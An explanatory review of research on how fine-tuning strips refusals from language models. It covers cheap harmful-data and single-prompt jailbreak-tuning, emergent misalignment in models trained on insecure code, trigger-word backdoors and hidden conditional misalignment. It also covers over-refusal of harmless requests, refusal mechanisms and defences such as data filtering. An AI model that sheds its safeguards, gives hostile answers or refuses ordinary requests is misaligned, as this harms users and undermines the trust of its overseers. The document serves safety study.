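The fine-tuned models in *Privacy Collapse* became careless with personal facts but still refused harmful tasks. Since 2023, however, researchers have removed refusals from many models by fine-tuning them on answers to harmful requests, sometimes with only 10 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data has less predictable effects on refusals, ranging from almost none to severe. A model trained on a single bad habit, such as writing insecure code, usually still refuses openly harmful requests but can start giving hostile or dangerous answers to innocent ones.

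### The first cases

In late 2023, three groups showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could undo a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat on their own hardware. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tuned the stronger GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tuned the largest Llama 2 model. The table gives the share of harmful test requests for which the response met each group's standard of success.

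| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Standard of success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | GPT-4 gives the reply its worst rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 | Same | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | Same | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | A researcher judges the reply harmful | 6.8% | 94.9% |
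| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Not published | The model doesn't refuse | 5.0% | 99.4% |

The 10-example run on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times. Qi and colleagues tested both models on 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. None of these requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply in general, not just to repeat the examples.

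Training data that looks harmless can also undo refusals. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote 10 examples with no harmful content that taught the model to see itself as completely obedient. The success rate rose to as much as 87.3% on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on Llama 2. The test requests repeated the obedient role, but this wording had not worked on the original models. None of the screening tools the researchers tried flagged the examples.

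Zhan and colleagues got their training answers from an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model than GPT-4. The tuned GPT-4 answered 56 of 59 test requests (94.9%), while the original answered four. Three of those four were borderline, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The tuned model at first refused six of 16 harder requests, and it answered those only after further conversation had made it more compliant. Tuning barely changed GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245.

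The study of Llama 2 70B used LoRA on a single graphics card for less than $200, and the model did as well as before on two general tests. Refusals fell from 744 to 5 out of 783, so 99.4% of replies were not refusals. That figure is not directly comparable with the others because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the price soon fell to under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and under $2.50 for Llama 3 70B.

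### Hosted models in 2025

By 2025, OpenAI and others were screening customers' uploads, so the 2023 results no longer showed what would happen to a hosted model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that three companies then offered for fine-tuning, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Most experiments mixed 100 harmful examples with many harmless ones, and an average training job cost about $50.

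The researchers fine-tuned each model to be especially responsive to a particular kind of jailbreak. They scored replies to 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a specific and convincing one. The most effective version scored close to 1 on every model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples without a jailbreak raised GPT-4o's score only to about 0.35, possibly because screening and dilution with harmless data weakened the attack. Three of the four OpenAI models kept roughly their original MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell.

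Murphy and colleagues also suggest that newer models may be more vulnerable than older ones, though they compared only a few. They tested models that companies let customers tune, which were not always the companies' best.

### Training on a single prompt

Modern alignment training hasn't stopped further tuning from undoing refusals in open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on 10 harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 70% on Gemma 2 2B and to 72–79% on Qwen2.5 7B. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was no more resistant.

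In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used reinforcement learning with a single prompt to undo refusals in 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a fake news article that could cause panic, and the researchers supplied no example answer. Each model wrote eight answers at a time, a second model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores rewarded detailed compliance with the request, so refusals scored poorly.

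The training was more extensive than "one prompt" suggests, because the process repeated many times and the judge, GPT-4.1, provided new information with each score. Surprisingly, although the prompt concerned fake news, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B then complied with requests across most of the 44 categories in Sorry-Bench, a test of refusals.

The size of the change depends strongly on the test. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-OSS-20B. The last column is for a publicly available version whose weights had been edited, without fine-tuning, to suppress refusals.

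| Test | Original | After training on one prompt | Public edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| Sorry-Bench | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 18% |

The edited version seems to have lost every safeguard when tested on AdvBench, but it looks fairly harmless on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT judges answers by a stricter standard, which probably explains part of the gap, though the two tests also use different requests. Across all 15 models, training on one prompt scored higher than the public edited versions on a combined measure of attack success and retained ability (79% against 69%). This training usually reduced the models' ability by only a few percent.

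Microsoft (2026) describes using the same approach to undo the safety training of a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, with 10 prompts, all about sexual content. The company adds that alignment still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. That is compatible with the experiments, because ordinary users of a deployed model can't retrain it.

### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

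Training on data other than harmful answers can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and that wasn't disclosed. Afterwards, the model sometimes produced answers that praised Nazis, called for AI to enslave humans or suggested hiring a hitman to deal with a husband. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

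The researchers call this emergent misalignment, which differs from losing refusals. The models they trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models they had trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become hostile in the same way. A developer who measured only the attack success rate could therefore miss the problem.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't appear to when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models,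 and a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, can cause it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies across evaluation questions. The 20% figure comes from just eight questions, so it doesn't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Mixing in harmless data can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the usual questions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

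| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Normal questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training afterwards on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations didn't solve this either. Models could look normal on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. The earlier result on educational code also needs qualifying, because Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the question mentioned an educational purpose. Their experiments are small and artificial, but they suggest the harmless data suppressed the bad behaviour without removing it.

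In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless they included a few chosen words. By their standard, the tuned model responded harmfully to 4.2% of requests without the words and 63.3% of requests with them.

### Models that process images

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that accepts images, on about 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and a judge model scored the replies for misalignment from 0 to 100. The tuned model averaged 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. These averages use the worst of three replies to each question, so a typical reply would score lower.

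With the smallest LoRA adapter tested, the text score was only 1.2, close to the original model's, but the image score was 39.12. A developer who tested only with text would have seen almost no change. The paper reports the same image score, with the same margin of error, for a different run in which only 10% of the data was harmful. One of the two may be a mistake, so the claim that 10% is enough needs checking.

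Although the title refers to agents, the model only answered questions. The study measured misalignment, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the model would stop refusing.

### When the training data is harmless

Many companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, so it matters whether doing so can accidentally weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of everyday instructions and answers.

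| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These increases are substantial but much smaller than those from harmful examples. On Llama 2, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while more passes over the data didn't necessarily do so.

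GPT-4 seemed to do much worse in another early test. Pelrine and colleagues report that fine-tuning it on harmless datasets raised its average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. OpenAI's filter blocked their harmful datasets but let the harmless ones through. Their GPT-3.5 results are a reason to compare studies cautiously. They scored the untuned model at 4.33, whereas Qi and colleagues had scored it at 1.13 with a similar method and different requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples then raised the score by 0.52 in Pelrine's study and 3.62 in Qi's.

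Further tuning can also weaken safety in newer models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples lowered its safety score from about 5 to below 1. The score fell only to about 4 while the weights were changing fastest, then dropped sharply, so a check early in training could miss most of the decline. The score comes from a model that rates replies, so it can't be converted into the share of harmful requests answered.

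By contrast, when Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to label film reviews as positive or negative, its harmful score hardly changed. Training on harmful data raised the score substantially. The researchers had chosen a low learning rate partly because it didn't make the model much more harmful, so the result shows only that training on film reviews is safe in at least one setting. Murphy and colleagues found that harmless data had only a limited effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B across several learning rates.

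The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) took three models that accept speech and tuned them on recordings of ordinary questions. They compared random samples with samples closest in meaning to harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on spoken AdvBench requests for Kimi-Audio, whose rate was 4.6% before this tuning.

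| Share of the recordings used | Random sample | Closest in meaning to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 32.7% | 16.9% |

The 87.1% is the worst case in the study. On a second test, the same tuned model's rate rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%. The other two models were less affected, and different features of the recordings weakened their refusals most. Tuning on random samples usually weakened refusals too, but tuning on a random half of the recordings made Kimi-Audio slightly safer on both tests. Because results vary so much between samples, one fine-tuning run is not enough to show that a dataset is safe.

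Roh and colleagues brought the rate close to zero either by putting a written safety instruction in the system prompt or by training only on the recordings furthest from harmful requests. Both remedies address accidental damage rather than deliberate misuse.

Removing harmful examples from a dataset may not be enough to preserve a model's safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that retraining LLaVA, an early model that accepts images, on cleaned data only partly restored its safety. With the original data, LoRA had weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did. LoRA's advantage in limiting memorization therefore doesn't extend to refusals, at least in that model.

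### Demonstrations, distribution and misuse

There is now strong evidence that further tuning can remove refusals. Researchers have done this to models from at least seven developers, both through hosted services and on downloaded weights. There is less evidence for the newest systems, because the commercial models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier.

People also distribute models with the refusals already removed, so anyone who downloads one can skip the training. The uncensored Llama 2 70B that supplied training answers for GPT-4 was already available in 2023. Russinovich and colleagues could use publicly released edited versions from each model family they tested for the comparison in their 2026 study. These examples show that the models are easy to find, but not how many people use them or for what purpose. *Badllama 3* points out that someone could share a LoRA adapter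 of under 100 megabytes that strips the safeguards from any copy of Llama 3, but it doesn't report that anyone has. Lermen and colleagues chose not to release their weights or training data.

None of these studies documents a crime or injury involving a model with its refusals removed. But they test models in a laboratory and don't track what happens to downloaded copies, so they can't show that such misuse is rare.

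The harm a model can do after fine-tuning depends on its capabilities. A few examples of compliance don't teach a model chemistry or hacking. Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers, and it stayed about as capable as before, so its skill must have come from its earlier training. Fine-tuning changed which requests it would apply that skill to. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues considered the risk of misuse from existing models limited, but expected later ones to be much more dangerous.

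An attack success rate measures this skill poorly because even a strict judge usually rates how convincing an answer is, without checking whether it would work. Murphy and colleagues recommend that companies assume the safeguards will fail completely, and that they test before release whether the model could then help someone cause severe harm.

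## Why does so little training undo refusals?

Refusals are probably easy to undo because alignment training changes relatively little in the model. It mostly affects how a reply begins, and a small part of the network's internal signals seems to determine whether the model refuses. Later training can make the model answer instead, while preserving most of its knowledge and often its ability to recognize a harmful request. Researchers disagree about how easily training on harmless data can undo refusals, apparently mainly because some updated every weight while others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

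### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment training had mostly taught the model these openings. They compared the next-token probabilities of the base and aligned models at each position in harmful answers to the same requests. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer is past those tokens, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

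The probability of a complete answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training cuts the probability of the opening from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the probability of the rest unchanged, the complete answer becomes 500 times less likely. But once anything gets the model past the opening, the rest is just as likely as before. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, they succeeded 57.0% of the time.

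Ordinary alignment training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes the text that would follow one.

This also helps explain why a few harmful examples do so much damage. The aligned model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so training changes the probabilities of those tokens most. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

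If the opening of a response matters this much, protecting it should protect refusals. The researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. With this penalty, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also reports that holding a model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens preserved refusals.

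Alignment can be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard form, including well into the reply. But shallow alignment only partly explains why so little training undoes refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. This helped against several kinds of attack and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo the refusals.

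### An internal signal for refusal

At each layer, a network represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of possible vectors. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Adding it to the models' vectors made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests.

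If refusal depends on one direction among thousands, a small change to the weights could undo it. That alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning for another purpose would affect refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the direction drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, and that limiting the drift reduced the loss of safety.

More than one direction in a model's activations probably controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later work that found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that each had its own direction, although they shared a common core.

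Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each in models' internal activations. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas strengthening the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing how harmful it represents the request to be. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

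### Reverting towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, and they argue that a model given further training holds on to what it learned from the larger dataset. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

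The proof assumes that the model learns from all the data at once, whereas real training happens in stages. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers call the main theoretical limitation.

In one experiment, researchers saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each copy on the outputs of another. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, before the decline levelled off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

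This pattern fits a return to the behavior the models learned in pretraining, but the unsafe examples also taught them to give unsafe answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a better test, because any loss of refusals couldn't come from imitating harmful answers.

### What 100 harmless examples changed

Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, September 2026). They tested each model as released and after extra alignment training on 256 or 10,000 safety examples. The table shows attack success rates when training could change every weight and when it used LoRA.

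| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

These results only partly support elasticity. Harmless data did undo refusals, but the models trained with 10,000 extra safety examples lost less of their refusal behavior than those trained with 256.

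Earlier work had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual examples whose training updates conflict with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Attack success on Llama still reached 53–71% after training on these examples, compared with 63–83% for random ones. Conflict seems to make the loss of refusals worse, but the loss doesn't depend on it.

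In their own explanation, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining. Alignment training then connects those representations to a refusal, and later training disrupts that connection near the network's output.

To look for this disruption, they estimated Fisher information, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the weights affects the probability of a particular answer. For safety, the answer was a refusal of a harmful request. For comparison, they used correct answers to science questions. A model may be very sensitive to some combinations of weight changes and hardly affected by others. Sharpness is its sensitivity to the combination that matters most. If the sharpness is λ and the weights move a short distance α in that direction, the model's behaviour shifts by about

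½ × λ × α².

The same small movement therefore has ten times the effect when sharpness is ten times as high.

Before the extra alignment training, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science. The extra training cut the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the last layer's sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science. In the middle layers, the sharpness for refusals kept falling. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller loss than the loss of refusals.

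The change in sharpness may partly result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The estimate uses the size of the training update that each refusal would produce, which is larger when the model gives the refusal a lower probability. The researchers drew their safety requests from the dataset they had used for the extra alignment training, so low sharpness on those requests could mean that the model had learned those refusals well. Neither point readily explains why sharpness rose only near the output, so that pattern is better evidence for the routing explanation than the 11.2-fold figure.

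*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a different account, in which alignment depends from the start on a few sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but the paper proves that curvature can steer it into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long makes that loss 16 times as large.

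That predicts a slow start and a sudden collapse. Qwen3-8B behaved this way in the Dolly experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. They also found that harmless training steadily moved the model's weights in the direction that harmful training would have moved them. Llama 3.1 doesn't fit as well. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples did most of the damage, with attack success at 75.4%, compared with 71.2% after 5,000 examples. But the theory is about a measure of loss, which can keep growing after the attack success rate has levelled off.

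### Does the refusal signal survive?

Guo and colleagues also examined the layers of the fine-tuned Llama model as it began replying to a harmful request. They applied the network's final output step to the signals at each layer, as if the network ended there, and compared the highest score for a refusal word with the highest score for a compliance word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the model answered.

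They then copied the last layer's signals from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance. A high figure was likely, because almost nothing happens after the last layer, so copying its signals nearly had to copy the choice as well. Copying signals from earlier layers restored less. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model push the reply back towards compliance.

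Forcing every reply to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut attack success, from 85.7% to 34.9% on the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% on the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model must have kept its safety knowledge, since a fixed phrase adds none.

Qi, Panda and colleagues had already tried this on the Llama 2 base model, which had no alignment training. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to give instructions. The test therefore shows how much the opening of a reply matters, but it doesn't show that alignment has survived.

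Refusals also come back quickly with training. After fine-tuning models on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought attack success down to 0% with only 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, they used 50. The models' scores on general knowledge tests changed little in most cases, but those tests don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests too. That is possible, because when another team trained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals, the resulting model had 0% attack success but also refused 66.5% of harmless instructions.

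Other studies suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that loss on harmful content still varies with the weights in the same pattern after fine-tuning, and concludes that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted". *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that putting the original model's refusal direction back into a Llama 2 model tuned on medical data cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. The tuned model had never stopped refusing plain harmful requests, so the experiment shows that the old direction still works but doesn't show that it can restore lost refusals.

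Together, these results are fairly good evidence that lost refusals can be restored. The strongest evidence is the layer-by-layer scores and Zhao and colleagues' finding that the judgement of harm barely changes.

### Training that replaces refusal with compliance

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the important question is how training data changes the model's behaviour. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, training it on a helpful answer replaces a refusal with compliance. Training on harmful examples does the same. In both cases, the danger is that the model learns to refuse less in general.

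Whether a little training undoes refusals depends on how the model generalizes from it. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared two sets of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B initially refused at similar rates, 91% and 94%. Both sets had the same helpful answers. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.69 after training on the first set and 0.05 after training on the second. The researchers attribute the difference to a superficial cue that only the second set contained, so the model could learn a narrow exception for requests with that cue and keep refusing everything else.

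The effect depends on more than the shortcut. Another set also had no shortcut, but the model initially refused it only 33% of the time, and training on it led to a rate of just 0.11. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much.

Another experiment used four versions of the same 100 requests, all with the same answers. A judge model scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

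| Requests the model refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The more refusals the training had to overturn, the more harmful the model became. In a separate experiment, training on openly harmful data, almost all of which the model had refused at first, gave a harmfulness score of 4.64.

If the change from refusal to compliance causes the damage, then training on the same requests with refusals as the answers should be safe. The researchers tried this, and it produced the model that refused two thirds of harmless instructions. The test is inconclusive despite the model's perfect safety score, because a model that refuses most requests will look safe whether or not the theory is right.

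### Why the two studies disagree about harmless data

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that training on ordinary harmless data did little damage. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca raised its harm score on AdvBench only from 1.01 to 1.13. Guo and colleagues found attack success rates of up to 85.7% with only 100 examples.

The choice of model can't explain this, because both teams used Llama 3.1 8B. The data was also similar, although the cleaning may have helped a little. The measures differed more. Guo's team had a model judge whether replies to the same benchmark of 330 requests were unsafe, while Wang's team used other benchmarks, a search for refusal phrases and the 1–5 score. But Guo's team also saw the share of safe replies fall on a different test, StrongREJECT, from 90.5% to 47.0% for the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples.

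The training method is the most likely cause. Wang's team used small LoRA adapters. In Guo's own experiments, LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples left the released Llama model at 2.4%, while full fine-tuning on the same number raised it to 75.4%. That comparison keeps the model, dataset and test the same, so it can produce nearly the whole disagreement within one study. (The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes.)

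Guo's full fine-tuning also used settings that other researchers have found risky. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and tended to peak at batch sizes of 10 to 20. Guo's team used a learning rate of exactly 0.00005 and a batch size of 20. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor training settings often cause the safety loss that people blame on fine-tuning itself. With better settings, Kim's team cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%.

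Full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. A company would probably notice this and reject the model. But general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals, since Qwen lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples and still reached 63.6% attack success.

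The two findings are therefore compatible. Large changes to the weights can disrupt refusals whatever the data contains, while small changes weaken them mainly when the data trains the model to stop refusing. Nobody has yet tested this by using both training methods on both teams' datasets.

LoRA's protection also weakens with more data. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, attack success reached 44.8% on the released Llama model and 9.1% on Qwen. Qwen3-8B's collapse after 5,000 Dolly examples also occurred with LoRA. Using LoRA therefore doesn't guarantee that training on harmless data is safe.

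### Does the same explanation apply to memorized text?

The same explanation may apply in part to memorized text. Alignment training suppresses both harmful answers and memorized text, and further fine-tuning can bring both back, as it did with the books in Llama 3.1 405B. The book extractions by Ahmed and colleagues also fit the idea that the opening of a response matters, because even the systems that resisted extraction could recite long passages once they had begun.

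But none of these studies of refusal tested recitation. Ji and colleagues measured the safety of replies and the tone of film reviews. Guo and colleagues found that models kept most of their ability to answer questions about science and news, which shows that facts can survive fine-tuning but doesn't show whether exact wording can. Slight damage to a model could stop it from reciting a passage, which requires exact wording, but leave it able to comply with a harmful request, which it can do in many ways.

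The kind of training data that undoes refusals also seems to differ from the kind that helps recover books. A hundred everyday instructions can be enough to undo refusals, but Liu and colleagues recovered much more of *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on real novels than after training on synthetic stories. If both effects came only from weakening a general tendency to refuse, the synthetic stories should have worked about as well. Recovering a book may also require training that helps the model retrieve the text.

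An open-weight model with a public base version would allow a direct test of whether refusals and the suppression of memorized passages share a mechanism. Researchers could measure the model's refusals and the probabilities of particular memorized passages before alignment training, after it, and then repeatedly during fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data. If the passages became probable again as the refusals disappeared, a shared mechanism would be more plausible. Copying internal signals between the saved versions could then show whether the same layers control both.

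## Which other safeguards hold up better?

The most durable safeguards keep information away from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data has withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than the defences that researchers add afterwards. Access control can keep a private document out of reach whatever a user types. Neither method works in every case, though. Filtering only slightly reduced the hacking ability of one recent open-weight model, and access control doesn't protect data already in the weights.

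### Removing duplicates and personal data

Deduplication deletes extra copies of text from a dataset before training. Models memorize repeated text most readily, and web datasets contain a lot of it. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that near-duplicates make up up to 13.6% of some common datasets, and exact duplicates up to 19.4%.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes the best-known early test of deduplication. Researchers trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the web dataset C4. One was trained on the original data, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without repeated strings of 50 tokens. When generating text without a prompt, the two models trained on deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorized text as the first.

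Later results for deduplication were weaker. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found only a slight drop for the deduplicated Pythia models, perhaps because they were trained on their smaller dataset one and a half times, which reintroduced some of the repetition. Nasr and colleagues also saw the total fall slightly, but the deduplicated models emitted training text at a higher rate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some near-copies.

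Deduplication is still worth doing because it changes what the weights store, which offers some protection even against someone who has downloaded the model. But it can't help with a private letter that appears only once in the training data, and the StarCoder2 experiment showed that models memorize some passages from a single copy.

Developers can also delete personal data from the training data. Pattern matching finds email addresses and phone numbers, which have a fixed format, while names need a trained classifier. When the deletion works, later fine-tuning cannot recover the data, which may be why Llama 2 7B gave no correct Enron addresses in the Janus tests. However, Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's addresses exposed other people's. Much personal information also has no recognizable format. For example, a forum post about a rare illness in a small town may identify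 its writer without containing a name.

### Filtering out a dangerous subject

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to build models that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model had drawn up from 24,453 relevant papers. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
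2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous subject, while keeping ordinary biology.

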